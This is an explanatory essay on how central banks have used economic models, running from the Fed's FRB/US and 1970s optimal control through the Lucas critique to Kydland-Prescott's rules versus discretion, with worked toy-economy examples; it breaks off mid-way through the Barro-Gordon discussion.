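# Central banks and their economic models: the record of trusting an optimizer, from optimal control to AI

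## What a central bank's model does

A central bank is the public institution that manages a country's money, mostly by setting a short-term interest rate called the policy rate. Examples are the Federal Reserve (the Fed) in the United States, the Bank of England in Britain and the European Central Bank in the euro area. Since the 1960s, central bank economists have built large models of the economy, which are systems of equations solved by computer. They use them to forecast output and prices and to estimate the effects of a different policy rate. These economists have long disagreed about how far to trust the models and which parts of the decision to trust them with.

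On 28 October 2026 the Fed's rate-setting committee voted 10–2 to keep the policy rate between 3.75 and 4 per cent, according to Morningstar's *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026). Inflation was above the Fed's 2 per cent target, and the two dissenters wanted a rise, according to Xinhua's *U.S. Fed holds interest rate steady ahead of midterm elections* (2026). The committee had already raised the rate in September, for the first time in three years, but neither vote could do much about inflation that autumn.

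### From the policy rate to inflation

The policy rate is an overnight rate, and hardly any household or firm borrows overnight. It matters because banks and investors set rates on longer loans based on it and where they expect it to go next. Between December 2021 and June 2022, for example, the Bank of England raised its rate by just under one percentage point, while longer-term yields rose by nearly 1.7 points, partly because markets expected more increases (Burr and Willems, 2024, *About a rate of (general) interest*).

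More expensive credit then reduces spending. Spending depends on the real interest rate, which is the stated rate minus expected inflation. A saver who earns 2 per cent but expects prices to rise by 5 per cent expects to lose purchasing power, and so has a reason to spend now. Higher rates also move income from borrowers to savers, and borrowers change their spending more than savers do. Burr and Willems cite British survey evidence that borrowers cut their spending by £50 for every £100 added to their mortgage payments.

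Weaker spending leaves workers and machines idle, which holds down wages and prices. Economists call the link between idle capacity and inflation the Phillips curve. Inflation responds slowly because prices and wages change infrequently. Before the pandemic, only about a fifth of British prices changed in a given month, and wages typically changed once a year.

To measure the delay, Burr and Willems took the jumps in market interest rates within a 30-minute window around each Bank of England decision, when little other news could have caused them, and traced what the economy did afterwards. In data for 1997–2019, a surprise rise of one percentage point lowered the price level by 0.3 per cent, with the effect peaking after one year. Unemployment rose by half a percentage point, peaking after about a year and a half, and output fell by 1.3 per cent, with the largest fall after about two years.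 Prices can move before output because a stronger pound makes imports cheaper and firms that see a slowdown coming may hold back price increases. Other British studies put the effect on prices as high as 1 per cent. A central bank needs to know this effect to set rates, but the best available estimates differ by a factor of about three and are averages over a past that may not repeat.

A committee that sets the rate by today's inflation will therefore keep tightening after it has done enough, and start too late the next time. It has to act on a forecast, even though forecasts are uncertain. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, a review for the Bank, former Fed chair Bernanke (2024) points out that most data arrive late and are often revised, so even the current state of the economy has to be estimated. Many economists expected an American recession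 in 2023, but growth stayed strong. Bernanke thinks forecasts are still informative, but that their uncertainty grows quickly the further ahead they go.

Economists cannot directly measure two of the quantities that matter most, so they have to infer them from other data. The output gap is the percentage by which actual output is above or below the level the economy can sustain without rising inflation. The natural rate is the level of unemployment (written u*) or of the real interest rate (r*) at which inflation neither rises nor falls.

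### A toy economy

Two equations are enough to show the mechanism. They are an invention for the purpose, far simpler than anything a central bank uses. Write x for the output gap, π for inflation, i for the policy rate and t for the period:

x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) − 0.5(i(t) − π(t) − r*)

π(t+1) = π(t) + 0.25x(t)

The first equation carries four fifths of any output gap into the next period and takes half a point off the gap for each point by which the real interest rate exceeds r*. The second equation adds a quarter of a point to inflation for each point of output gap. In this example, r* is 1 per cent, the inflation target is 2 per cent, inflation starts at 4 per cent and the output gap starts at zero.

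The central bank in this economy follows a simple rule, a formula that sets the policy rate from two or three observed or estimated quantities. This one has the form of the rule that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993:

i = r* + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5x

In period 0 the rule gives 1 + 4 + 1 + 0 = 6 per cent. The real rate is then 6 − 4 = 2, one point above r*, so the gap in period 1 is −0.5. Inflation in period 1 depends on the gap in period 0, which was zero, so it stays at 4.

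In period 1 the rule gives 1 + 4 + 1 − 0.25 = 5.75. The next gap is 0.8 × (−0.5) − 0.5 × 0.75 = −0.775, and inflation falls for the first time, to 4 − 0.125 = 3.875.

In period 2 the rule gives 1 + 3.875 + 0.9375 − 0.3875 = 5.425. The gap falls to −0.62 − 0.275 = −0.895 and inflation to about 3.68.

| Period | Inflation | Output gap | Policy rate under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 6.00 |
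| 1 | 4.00 | −0.50 | 5.75 |
| 2 | 3.88 | −0.78 | 5.43 |
| 3 | 3.68 | −0.90 | 5.07 |

The policy lowers output in period 1 but doesn't lower inflation until later, so someone who judged it in period 1 might well call it a failure. The rule also depends on r*, which nobody can observe. If the central bank believes r* is zero when it is really 1, every rate it sets will be a point too low.

The first equation of the toy economy subtracts current inflation from the policy rate, as if everyone expected inflation to stay where it is. The opposite extreme is rational expectations, the assumption that people forecast as well as the model itself does, including what the central bank will do. The choice between such assumptions can greatly change the estimated power of monetary policy. In *The FRB/US Model*, Brayton, Laubach and Reifschneider (2014) raised the policy rate by one point in two runs of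 the Fed's main model, known as FRB/US, changing only how people in the model formed expectations. When they relied on past statistical patterns, the output gap fell by as much as 0.4 points. Under rational expectations, it fell by 0.1. The difference arose because the past patterns implied that rate rises tend to last, so long-term rates went up more.

### Forecasting, comparing and choosing

A central bank can use a model in three ways. In 2018 the Federal Reserve was using FRB/US in all three, according to the list of uses in *Macro Modeling at the FRB* (Herbst, 2018).

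The model's most modest use is to forecast where output and inflation are likely to go, given what the staff know now. A forecast should come with a range. When Brayton and colleagues ran FRB/US forward from early 2014 a thousand times, each time with random draws from the model's past errors, the central figure for unemployment at the end of 2016 was 5.4 per cent, and 70 per cent of the runs fell between 3.8 per cent, which would mean a boom, and 7.0 per cent, which would mean a bad slump.

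To compare policies, a central bank runs its model under different assumed paths for the policy rate. Bernanke's review for the Bank of England calls the results conditional forecasts, because each applies only if the rate follows the assumed path. If the central bank in the toy economy ignores the rule and holds the rate at 5 per cent, the real rate equals r*, the gap stays at zero and inflation stays at 4 per cent indefinitely. The model produces both this forecast and the one in the table, and policymakers choose between them.

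The third job is to choose the policy as well, which requires a loss function, a formula that scores outcomes by their distance from target. *Models for Forecasting and Policy Analysis* (Giannoni 2015) describes a typical one for the Fed, which adds up the squared distance of inflation from its goal, the squared distance of unemployment from its normal level, and the squared changes in the policy rate. Optimal control computes the path of the policy rate that makes this total as small as possible in a given model.

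In the toy economy, which policy scores better depends heavily on the formula. If each period is scored as (π − 2)² + x², with lower totals better, the rule scores 11.99 over periods 1 to 3 and the steady 5 per cent rate scores 12.00, which is practically a tie. With a fourth period added, the rule is clearly better, at 14.95 against 16.00, because the gains on inflation come late. If the output gap is also counted double, as a reasonable person might do, the steady rate is better, at 16.00 against 17.44. The economy is the same in each case, and only the horizon and a weight have changed. A real optimizer would search every possible path instead of comparing two, but its result would depend on those choices in the same way.

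The three jobs also differ in how mistakes can be detected. Economists can check a forecast against what happens later, but they can't fully check a comparison of policies because the central bank adopts only one of them. An optimized path has the same problem, and a search through thousands of paths also tends to pick those that look better than they are because of errors in the model.

### The model, the staff and the committee

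At the Fed in the 1990s, staff economists built the forecast together rather than taking it straight from a model. *Econometric Models and the Monetary Policy Process* (1996), by the Fed economists Reifschneider, Stockton and Wilcox, describes the routine before each of the eight meetings a year. A coordinator handed out common assumptions, most often that the policy rate would not change for six to eight quarters. Specialists in consumption, investment, trade, wages and other areas each revised their part of the forecast. The coordinator added up the parts and sent back the total, and the specialists adjusted again. They repeated this until the numbers settled.

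The staff used FRB/US to check their forecast. They worked out how much they would have to add to each of its equations to reproduce the forecast. Economists call these amounts add-factors, and a large one showed that the staff's view differed substantially from the model's result. Changes that staff or policymakers make by hand to a model's output are called judgement. The forecast relied on judgement from the start, "what if" questions were answered using a model with add-factors, and studies of policy rules mostly used an unadjusted model.

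The committee then voted. Its voting members are the seven governors in Washington, the president of the New York Fed, and four of the other eleven regional presidents in rotation. Members often disputed the staff's forecast. The staff did not recommend a policy or build the forecast around an optimal path. Reifschneider and colleagues explain that the members' views were too diverse to define a single "objective function", another name for a loss function. Other central banks divide the work differently. At the Bank of England, according to Bernanke, the staff write a first draft of the forecast but the committee approves it, so the people who vote on the interest rate are also responsible for the forecast.

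The recession of 1990–91 is a fair test of whether judgement helps, because the account by Reifschneider and colleagues includes the evidence that didn't fit. The recovery was unusually weak. Businesses complained that banks would not lend, and surveys of the banks supported them, but the Fed's model of the time gave bank lending no direct role in spending. When the staff searched the model's errors for signs of a credit shortage, they found hints but no proof. Households had spent less than the equations implied, but the shortfall was mostly in everyday goods and services, not in the large purchases that people finance with loans. The staff gave the credit explanation some weight anyway. Statisticians later revised household wealth down substantially, which explained part of the missing spending without a credit shortage and showed that some of the model's apparent error was due to bad data.

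The economist Christopher Sims reported in 2002 that, over a longer run, the staff's forecasts had been slightly better than those of FRB/US. The Richmond Fed's *Computer Models at the Fed* says that Fed staff told him they knew more about the current state of the economy but had no special foresight. Knowing more about current conditions is a real advantage, though a narrower one than the word "judgement" suggests.

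### Four ways a model can be opaque

A model is inspectable if people can read its assumptions and trace its outputs back to them. Otherwise it is opaque, and it can be opaque for different reasons.

The simplest reason a central bank's model can be opaque is that the bank has not published it. The Fed began using FRB/US in 1996 and put it on its website in 2014, with equations, coefficients, data and programs that anyone with the right software could run. Its economists had described the model in papers long before, but outsiders could not test it from those descriptions. This kind of opacity affects only outsiders, and a central bank can end it quickly by publishing the model.

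The size of these models is a harder problem to fix. FRB/US has about 380 equations, and the Fed's model of the world economy had nearly 1,400 in 1996. According to the Cleveland Fed's *Macroeconomic Models, Forecasting, and Policymaking*, complexity is the main disadvantage of such models and limits how well people can understand them. Brayton and colleagues could not estimate all the equations of FRB/US together, so they estimated them in pieces and then tested whether the assembled model behaved sensibly. A reader can check any single equation and still not understand why the full model produces the answer it does.

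Undocumented judgement can make even a tiny model opaque. In the toy economy, the rule sets the rate at 6 per cent and the gap for period 1 comes out at −0.5. If the central bank published −0.8 instead, the staff might have decided that spending is more sensitive to interest rates and changed the 0.5 in the first equation to 0.8. They might have cut their estimate of r* from 1 to 0.4. Or somebody might have had a bad feeling about the economy and subtracted 0.3. All three changes give exactly −0.8 but have different implications for the next decision, and nobody can tell them apart unless someone kept a note. Reifschneider and colleagues admitted the problem in 1996 and said that the staff dealt with it by accounting for every revision. Almost three decades later, Bernanke found judgements at the Bank of England that "paper over problems with the models" and may delay the discovery that the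 economy has changed.

Finally, a model's parameters may be fitted to data without having any stated economic meaning. The standard example is the vector autoregression, or VAR, which forecasts a handful of series, such as output, inflation and the policy rate, from their own past values. A computer fits the coefficients, and the economist supplies little beyond the list of series. Giannoni finds that VARs forecast relatively well, but calls them a "black box" because they don't explain why the numbers move. The 0.25 in the toy economy represents how inflation reacts to demand, so someone who knows about wage bargaining can say that it looks too high. That person would have no basis for disputing a single VAR coefficient, even if the model were small and the coefficient were published.

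Central banks have relied on models for each of the three jobs despite all these obstacles, with staff adjustments ranging from heavy to almost none. When was that reliance warranted, and what made it safe or unsafe?

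## Steering the economy by optimal control, 1964–1980

In the 1960s American economists built models large enough to simulate how a change in monetary policy would affect housing, investment, consumption and wages. Within a decade some American economists, including Fed staff, were using computers to work out which policy would have been best according to such a model. British enthusiasts persuaded Parliament to make the Treasury open its model to the public. Inflation meanwhile rose out of control in both countries. American consumer prices rose by 11 per cent in 1974 and by 13.5 per cent in 1980.

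### The Fed's first large model

In the early 1960s the Fed made policy without a model of how its actions affected the wider economy. The economist James Tobin criticized its board in 1961 for relying on "a general faith that virtue pays". Backhouse and Cherrier (2019), in *The ordinary business of macroeconometric modelling*, trace the model that followed to two groups with different motives. Daniel Brill, the Fed's head of research, wanted forecasts for the rate-setting committee and an account of how each policy instrument worked. Franco Modigliani of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Albert Ando of the University of Pennsylvania wanted to settle an argument over Milton Friedman and David Meiselman's claim that the quantity of money predicted output better than the spending flows that followers of Keynes relied on. A hundred pages of journal debate in 1965, all about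 equations with two variables, had failed to settle it.

The groups joined forces around 1966, and the Fed funded the work through the Social Science Research Council. Modigliani later dated the commission to 1964, but the other participants remembered it differently. Economists call the result the FMP model, for Federal Reserve, MIT and Penn, or the MPS model, the name that later stuck.

The model began with 65 to 70 behavioural equations, each describing how some group, such as home buyers or employers, reacts to prices, incomes and interest rates. By 1985 it had 124. Graduate students did much of the work. One took housing, another the effect of trade unions on wages, another the demand for mortgages, and each worked alone on the data for months before sending back a block of equations. A block could fit its own data well and still produce nonsense when combined with the others. To test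 the blocks together, the team fed the model's forecasts back into it for up to 38 quarters, and the numbers often moved far outside any plausible range. When a run of eight years stayed reasonably close to the real data, the team counted it a major achievement. For part of the autumn of 1967, Penn's computers were out of action, and Ando's group had to commute to Washington to run anything.

The two camps also disagreed about what to do when theory and data conflicted. In March 1968 Frank de Leeuw, who led the Fed's side with Edward Gramlich, reported that the model's errors shrank if current income had less weight in the consumption equations. Modigliani was surprised to find current income gone altogether, since people spend windfalls on cars and furniture, which was a sensible reason to include it. Each side kept its own version until 1969, and they didn't have a single model until early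 1970.

William McChesney Martin, who chaired the Fed until 1970, distrusted models like the Fed's, and so did his successor, Arthur Burns, although Burns was a distinguished economist himself. Before each meeting the staff prepared a document called the Bluebook, which was meant to set out three policy options. A board member and two staff economists recalled that Burns would ask the staff to write up the policy he already preferred as the middle option, which members tended to settle on. Lyle Gramley, a senior Fed economist, supported the modeling project but did not trust the model's forecasts. Backhouse and Cherrier find it unclear how much the model influenced policy in those years, but the Fed maintained it until 1995.

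### How optimal control works

Engineers had used control theory to guide aircraft and spacecraft, and some economists thought it could guide an economy. In the standard version of the method the model is linear, so that doubling a cause doubles its effect:

y(t+1) = A·y(t) + B·c(t) + e(t)

Here y is the list of things that describe the economy, such as inflation and unemployment, c is the list of policy instruments, and e is a shock that nobody can foresee. A holds the numbers that carry today's conditions into the next period, and B holds the effects of policy. The toy economy has this form (plus a constant for r*), with the output gap and inflation in y and the policy rate in c. The loss is quadratic, which means that it adds up squared misses:

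loss = sum over all periods of W·(y − target)² + V·(c − usual setting)²

The weights in W determine how much each target matters, and those in V make large swings in policy costly.

When the model is linear and the loss is quadratic, the policymaker can replace every unknown shock with its average and solve the problem as if the forecast were certain. This result is known as certainty equivalence. Kendrick (1976), in *Applications of Control Theory to Macroeconomics*, credits it to Herbert Simon and Henri Theil, who published it in the 1950s.

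Suppose the toy economy has inflation of 4 per cent and an output gap of −1, and the central bank wants a gap of zero in the next period. Without shocks, an interest rate of 3.4 per cent achieves that. If output is also hit by a shock of either +1 or −1, with equal odds, a rate of 3.4 per cent leaves the gap at +1 or −1, and the average squared miss is 1. A rate of 4.4 per cent leaves it at +0.5 or −1.5, and the average is 1.25. Without the shock, the two figures would have been 0 and 0.25. The shock adds 1 to both, so 3.4 per cent is still the better choice, and a bigger shock would not change that.

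In *Interim Staff Report*, a paper for the Fed's rate-setting committee, Kalchbrenner (1976) described how this would work over several years. The computer finds the best policy path for the whole period, assuming no surprises, and the policymaker carries out only the first quarter's settings. When new data arrive, the computer recalculates the path from the economy's current state. The alternative is to work backwards from the final period and derive a formula that gives the best setting in any situation. Both methods give the same result under the standard conditions, but the second took too much computing for a model as big as the Fed's.

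Large models do not meet the standard conditions for certainty equivalence, because they are not linear. Hall, Harnett and Stephenson (1988), in *Optimal control of stochastic non-linear models*, measured how much this matters in the Bank of England's forecasting model, which had about 600 variables. They looked for the path of government spending that would keep Britain's external current account in balance from 1988 to 1990. The best path calculated without shocks missed the target by about 20 on a standard measure of error. When they simulated the same policy 500 times with random shocks, the average outcome missed by 71. Correcting for this reduced the error to 11. Certainty equivalence also assumes that policymakers know how strong their instruments are, and Kalchbrenner warned that if they don't, the best policy will probably be more cautious.

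### What the optimizers recommended

By 1976 Kendrick could count about 60 applications of control theory to 39 economic models, covering eight countries. He plotted some of the results as arrows on a chart of inflation against unemployment, each running from a country's actual averages to its averages under the "optimal" policy. The arrows pointed towards lower unemployment but higher inflation. For the Eisenhower years this trade-off looked like a real improvement. For the Kennedy years it was only slightly better than moving along an ordinary Phillips curve, so most of the change came from the preference for low unemployment that the economists had put into the loss function themselves.

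One of these exercises came from inside the Fed. In *Optimal Macroeconomic Control Policies*, Craine, Havenner and Tinsley (1976) looked back at the fourteen quarters from the start of 1971 to the middle of 1974. They used MINNIE, a condensed version of the MPS model with 61 variables instead of 187. The instruments were the quantity of money and government spending. The loss function gave squared unemployment twice the weight of squared inflation, with both measured from zero, and added small penalties for rising inflation and volatile interest rates.

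For comparison, Craine and colleagues ran the actual policy of those years through the same model, which gave average unemployment of 5.49 per cent, average inflation of 4.29 per cent and a loss of 1,115. Using only the money supply, the optimizer reduced the loss to 972. It expanded the money supply quickly in the first three quarters to end the 1970 recession, and average unemployment fell to 4.37 per cent while average inflation rose to 5.21 per cent. Adding government spending as a second instrument reduced the loss only slightly more, to 943, but let both instruments move more smoothly. They concluded that policy should have been much more expansionary at the start.

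That conclusion depends heavily on the weights. Going by the averages alone, actual policy scores 2 × 5.49² + 4.29² = 78.7 per quarter, against 65.3 for the optimized money path. If inflation counts double instead of unemployment, actual policy scores 66.9 and the optimized path 73.4, so the Fed does better. Craine and colleagues thought the real policymakers probably had a different loss function from theirs. They also gave their optimizer the true later values of everything the model did not explain, which no committee has, and the period included the oil shock.

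They then removed the penalty on moving the instruments, to see how well an aggressive policy could do. The loss dropped to 749. Unemployment averaged 3.5 per cent and inflation 3.6 per cent, both better than the historical averages. But the policy was absurd, with government spending swinging violently and going negative in two quarters. The cause was a term in MINNIE's wage equation that lowered wage growth whenever unemployment rose. The optimizer repeatedly drove unemployment almost to zero for a quarter, which set off a burst of inflation, and then made unemployment jump, which held wages down by more than the boom had pushed them up.

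Craine and colleagues said that nobody could seriously consider this strategy and that the effect was specific to the model. They could tell because the spending path was ridiculous and because they could trace the result to one term in one equation. In the earlier runs, the penalties on policy changes had kept the optimizer away from this flaw without anyone needing to know about it. Treated as vectors, the extreme policy and the moderate one were 116 degrees apart, so scaling up the moderate policy would not have produced the extreme one.

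In the 1970s, some economists wanted to replace the Fed's menu of simulations with a single policy calculated by optimal control, according to an account quoted in Chatelain and Ralf's *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020). But Kalchbrenner told the committee in January 1976 that "no one, now or in the foreseeable future, seriously advocates" setting policy that way. Either the advocates were less vocal than the later account suggests, or he was reassuring the committee.

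He defended the method against the complaint that nobody knows the right loss function. A committee has to weigh inflation against unemployment anyway, he argued, and declining to write down the weights doesn't remove the difficulty. But for practical use he proposed only dividing the next three years into three periods and running the model with two possible rates of money growth in each. This would produce eight forecasts that members could compare without agreeing on a loss function. The subcommittee he worked for recommended at least three alternative forecasts at each quarterly briefing, with ranges of probable error.

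### Britain opens the Treasury's model

Jeremy Bray, a Labour politician who also did research in econometrics, thought Britain was a natural candidate for optimal control because its government held nearly all the instruments of economic policy. It controlled a majority in Parliament, and the Treasury instructed the Bank of England. In *Predictive Control of a Stochastic Model of the U.K. Economy*, Bray (1974) also considered the existing practice dangerous. Governments hardly ever chose a policy if the forecast showed output straying by more than 0.5 per cent of GDP from its full-employment path in the year ahead, but his own small model had a standard error of 1.75 per cent.

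To test such fine adjustment, Bray took the role of chancellor in a simulation. For each spring from 1974 to 1978, he read the model's forecast, chose a budget, and let random shocks determine the outcome. In 1976 he responded to a strong trade balance by raising the value of the pound in two steps of 5 per cent. A year later the model forecast a deficit, and he devalued by 10 per cent. These changes did not clearly improve on leaving policy alone. Bray conceded that the gain from optimal control might also be slight, but he wanted to know how much control was possible. To set the loss function, he proposed asking politicians what priority, from 0 to 10, they would give to reducing inflation by one percentage point if it were at 6 per cent, and if it were at 2 per cent. He sketched one set of answers for a Labour government and another for a Conservative one.

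Bray was back in Parliament by the time the Industry Bill came before it, and officials came to call part of the resulting law "the Bray schedule". That part, *Industry Act 1975, Schedule 5* (1975), required the Treasury to keep a model of the economy on a computer and let the public use it during office hours, for a reasonable fee, to make forecasts on their own assumptions. The Treasury also had to publish its own forecasts at least twice a year, with margins of error where possible. From time to time it had to publish the forecast errors that would have remained even if its assumptions had been right.

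The Treasury was hardly ready. In October 1975, according to Hansard (1975), the official record of Parliament, the minister Edmund Dell told Bray that the Treasury did not yet have an adequate forecasting model of the monetary sector. The following April he was still negotiating with computer bureaux over public access (Hansard, 1976). The duty outlasted the government that had accepted it. Conservative ministers looked into repealing it after taking office in 1979. Shepherd (1979), in the Treasury memo *Industry Act Amendments*, had advised against touching the schedule because it had passed largely on Conservative votes, and officials repeated the point in HM Treasury's *Industry Bill* (1979). Britain's present official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, publishes its model's code so that people can run it on their own assumptions (OBR, 2025).

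Dell's answer of October 1975 also promised a committee on what the Treasury called policy optimisation. James Ball, principal of the London Business School, chaired the committee. Its members included the Oxford economist James Mirrlees, the econometrician Denis Sargan and officials from the Treasury and the Bank of England. Its terms of reference, in Hansard, were to consider how far optimal control had developed as a tool of economic policy and to recommend whether the Treasury could and should use it.

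The government published the Ball Report on 18 April 1978 (Hansard, 1978). Ten years later, Hall and colleagues picked out its three main objections to optimal control. The first was that economists did not know which model of the economy was correct. The second was that nobody had identified a suitable objective for the optimizer. The third was that people who understand what the government is doing will change their behaviour when the policy changes, so the model will no longer describe them.

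Terence Higgins, a Conservative MP, thought ministers could deal with the second objection themselves. He asked in an exchange in Hansard that May whether there was any reason they should not state their objectives explicitly and so supply the formula that Ball needed. Joel Barnett, for the Treasury, promised to bear it in mind. The government's formal response, also in Hansard, was to appoint three economists for research, use more academic consultants, and give the Treasury's existing academic panel an independent chairman and a wider remit. Optimal control would "continue to be studied". In 1988 Hall and colleagues still thought the main obstacle to using optimal control was uncertainty about the economy's true structure.

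### The Lucas critique

After the oil price rise of 1973, the big models repeatedly under-predicted inflation. Forecasters compensated with add-factors, raising the constant in any equation whose predictions had been running too low. This worked well. Backhouse and Cherrier cite evidence that adjusted forecasts based on guesses about events outside the model were more accurate than unadjusted ones that used the true figures, and businesses paid commercial forecasters largely for the adjustments.

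In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the Chicago economist Robert Lucas accepted that the models forecast well in the short term, but argued that the features that made them do so were unrelated to their ability to compare policies. The equations summarise how people decide to spend, invest and set wages. Those decisions depend on people's expectations, which depend on how the government behaves. A simulation of a new policy keeps the old equations, so it assumes that people will go on expecting the old policy.

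The Phillips curve was one of Lucas's examples, and some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose that the natural rate of unemployment is 6 per cent and that inflation exceeds what people expect by one point for every point by which unemployment is below 6:

inflation = expected inflation + (6 − unemployment)

If inflation has been around 2 per cent for years, people expect it to stay there. An economist who ignores expectations will then find the relationship inflation = 8 − unemployment in the data, and will report that the country can have 4 per cent unemployment if it accepts 4 per cent inflation. The government chooses this combination, and for a while it works. Then people come to expect 4 per cent inflation, and the relationship becomes inflation = 10 − unemployment. With inflation at 4 per cent, unemployment is now back at its original 6 per cent. To hold unemployment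 at 4 per cent, the government would need inflation of 6 per cent, and later 8. The economist notices only that the equation's inflation forecasts are 2 points too low, adds 2 to the constant, and forecasts well again.

MINNIE's designers avoided the crude form of this mistake by ruling out any permanent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. But the wage term that the optimizer exploited in 1976 was the kind of pattern Lucas had in mind, because workers who had been through two or three deliberate slumps would expect the next one and bargain accordingly.

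Christopher Sims replied in 1982 that governments rarely change policy in the sense that Lucas's argument requires. Most decisions resemble ones the central bank has made many times before. People already allow for moves of that size, and the data economists used to estimate the equations include their reactions. A model can therefore still be useful for predicting the effects of an ordinary rate change, even if it would be a poor guide to a new monetary system.

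The evidence fits that division fairly well. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith studied wages in Britain from 1857 and in the United States from 1892. They found two major shifts in the wage equations, one when countries left the gold standard in 1914 and another when the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates broke down in the late 1960s. The second came just as Modigliani's team was estimating the equations of the FMP model. But in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard found little sign that the Fed's drastic change of policy in October 1979 had altered the Phillips curve before 1982, though it quickly altered the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates. So even a deliberate change of policy may take years to affect how people set wages.

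Chatelain and Ralf think the profession overreacted to Lucas's critique and to the argument against control theory that Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott published in 1977. They believe these criticisms kept useful methods, including ones for dealing with uncertain models, out of monetary policy for at least a decade.

### Slack that was not there

A policymaker who avoided the problem Lucas identified could still set policy badly by misjudging how much spare capacity the economy had. In the early 2000s Athanasios Orphanides, an economist at the Fed, examined the figures that policymakers had available in the 1970s. Official estimates early in that decade were based on a normal unemployment rate of about 4 per cent and productivity growth that continued at its post-war pace. Both assumptions proved too optimistic. In 1975 official estimates put output more than 10 per cent below what the economy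 could sustain, but later estimates put that year's shortfall at about half that size or less. Orphanides calculated that a rule like Taylor's, applied to the figures available at the time, would have produced interest rates close to those the Fed set.

The natural rate of unemployment in MINNIE was 4.8 per cent, but later estimates for the early 1970s are nearer 6. The optimized money path held unemployment at 4.37 per cent on average, a mild boom in the model. With a natural rate of 6 per cent, the boom would have been a big one, and inflation would probably have ended up well above the model's prediction of 5.21 per cent. The advice to expand faster in 1971 therefore looks worse now than it did in 1976.

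In the toy economy, with inflation at 4 per cent and a true gap of zero, the rule gives an interest rate of 6 per cent. A central bank that mistakenly believes the gap is −3 sets the rate at 1 + 4 + 1 − 1.5 = 4.5 per cent. The real rate is then 0.5 per cent, half a point below r*, and output rises above its sustainable level. In the table, the central bank's estimate stays 3 points below the true gap throughout.

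| Period | Believed gap | True gap | Policy rate | Inflation | Inflation with the gap measured correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.00 | 0.00 | 4.50 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | −2.75 | 0.25 | 4.63 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | −2.61 | 0.39 | 4.79 | 4.06 | 3.88 |
| 3 | −2.55 | 0.45 | 4.96 | 4.16 | 3.68 |
| 4 | −2.54 | 0.46 | 5.14 | 4.27 | 3.46 |
| 10 | −2.81 | 0.19 | 5.81 | 4.81 | 2.38 |

Inflation keeps climbing even though the central bank raises its rate in every period. Inflation settles at 5 per cent, where the rule adds 1.5 points to the rate for excess inflation and subtracts 1.5 points for slack that does not exist.

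If the estimate of the gap is 3 points too low, the inflation forecast will be 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 points too low every time, which is a warning sign. The usual remedy in the 1970s was to adjust the forecast with an add-factor. Adding 0.75 points would make the inflation forecasts perfect, but it would not correct the estimate of the gap or the policy rate based on it.

Repeated rises in import prices could produce the same forecast errors even if estimates of slack were correct, and many Keynesian economists blamed the decade's inflation mainly on oil and food. That explanation fits the peaks of 1974 and 1980 better than it fits the earlier rise in American inflation, from under 2 per cent in 1965 to almost 6 per cent in 1970.

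Political pressure may also explain the policy. Backhouse and Cherrier, citing work on Burns's diary, describe his decisions as largely a response to it. A chairman who knew that the gap was zero but wanted a boom would also have set 4.5 per cent, so the interest rates of the time cannot show whether the Fed misjudged the economy or yielded to pressure. The recollections about the Bluebook count against a purely technical explanation. If Burns had the middle option written to match a policy he had already chosen, better staff estimates of slack might not have changed it.

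## Rules against discretion, from 1977

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, argued that a central bank would produce too much inflation even with accurate estimates of slack and no political pressure. They imagined a policymaker with a correct model and an objective that everyone agrees on. If the policymaker chooses again in each period whichever policy looks best at the time, which economists call discretion, the outcome is worse than under commitment, where the policymaker keeps to an earlier plan even when tempted to depart from it.

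According to a footnote, Kydland and Prescott had originally set out to show that optimal control would work in an economy where people have rational expectations. They noticed that the optimal control solution was not the best one available, but at first considered this a minor problem. Criticism from Christopher Sims helped change their minds.

### The houses on the flood plain

Many economists at the time thought a rule could never beat discretion, since a policymaker free to choose can always do what the rule would have done. In *Rules and Discretion in Monetary Policy*, Dwyer quotes Stephen Turnovsky making this argument in 1977.

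Kydland and Prescott illustrate their answer with the example of a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built there, but once houses are standing, it is best to protect them with dams and levees. If the government announced that it would build no levees and people believed it, they would live elsewhere. But people can predict that a government that always does what is best at the time will protect any houses that exist, so they build there, and the army engineers then build the levees. Patents raise the same problem. Once somebody has invented a product, it is best to let everyone copy it, but few people would invent anything if they expected the government to allow that.

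The general argument needs only two periods. Let p1 and p2 be the government's policies, x1 and x2 what people do in each period, and S a measure of how well society does. People choose x1 partly according to the p2 they expect. A government that can commit itself at the start chooses p2 so that

∂S/∂p2 + (∂S/∂x2)(∂x2/∂p2) + [∂S/∂x1 + (∂S/∂x2)(∂x2/∂x1)](∂x1/∂p2) = 0

The first two terms are the second policy's effects in its own period. The long last term is its effect on the first period, when people act on the policy they expect. By the second period, x1 is already fixed (any houses have already been built), so a government that optimises again leaves that term out. The two answers agree only if the expected policy had no influence on x1, or if x1 makes no difference to how well society does.

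The government in the example takes the whole future into account each time it chooses, so short-sightedness does not cause the problem. It has no reason to consider how its choice affected people's earlier decisions, because it can no longer change those decisions.

This was a direct attack on the quarterly recalculation that Kalchbrenner had described to the Fed's committee a year earlier. Recalculating does harm when policymakers treat people's expectations as fixed, but not when it only carries out a plan that people already understood, such as a known response to a rise in the oil price. Kydland and Prescott concluded that with rational expectations "there is no way control theory can be made applicable to economic planning".

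Kydland and Prescott also simulated policymakers who estimate a model, choose the policy that is optimal under it, find that people's behaviour has changed, and estimate again. In most of their examples, this process settled on an inferior policy. In some it never settled, and the attempts at stabilisation made the economy less stable.

### Three per cent inflation for nothing

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, reduced the monetary version of the argument to one line. The central bank chooses inflation, π, after people have formed an expectation of it, πe. Its loss is

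(a/2)π² − b(π − πe)

The first term is the harm from inflation, and the second is the benefit of unexpected inflation. Inflation above what employers and workers expected lowers unemployment for a while, which is a gain if taxes and unemployment benefits keep employment too low. It also reduces the real value of government debt. The United States had about $1 trillion of debt in 1981, so Barro and Gordon estimated that an unexpected 1 per cent of inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government. That was more than the government earned from issuing money that year.

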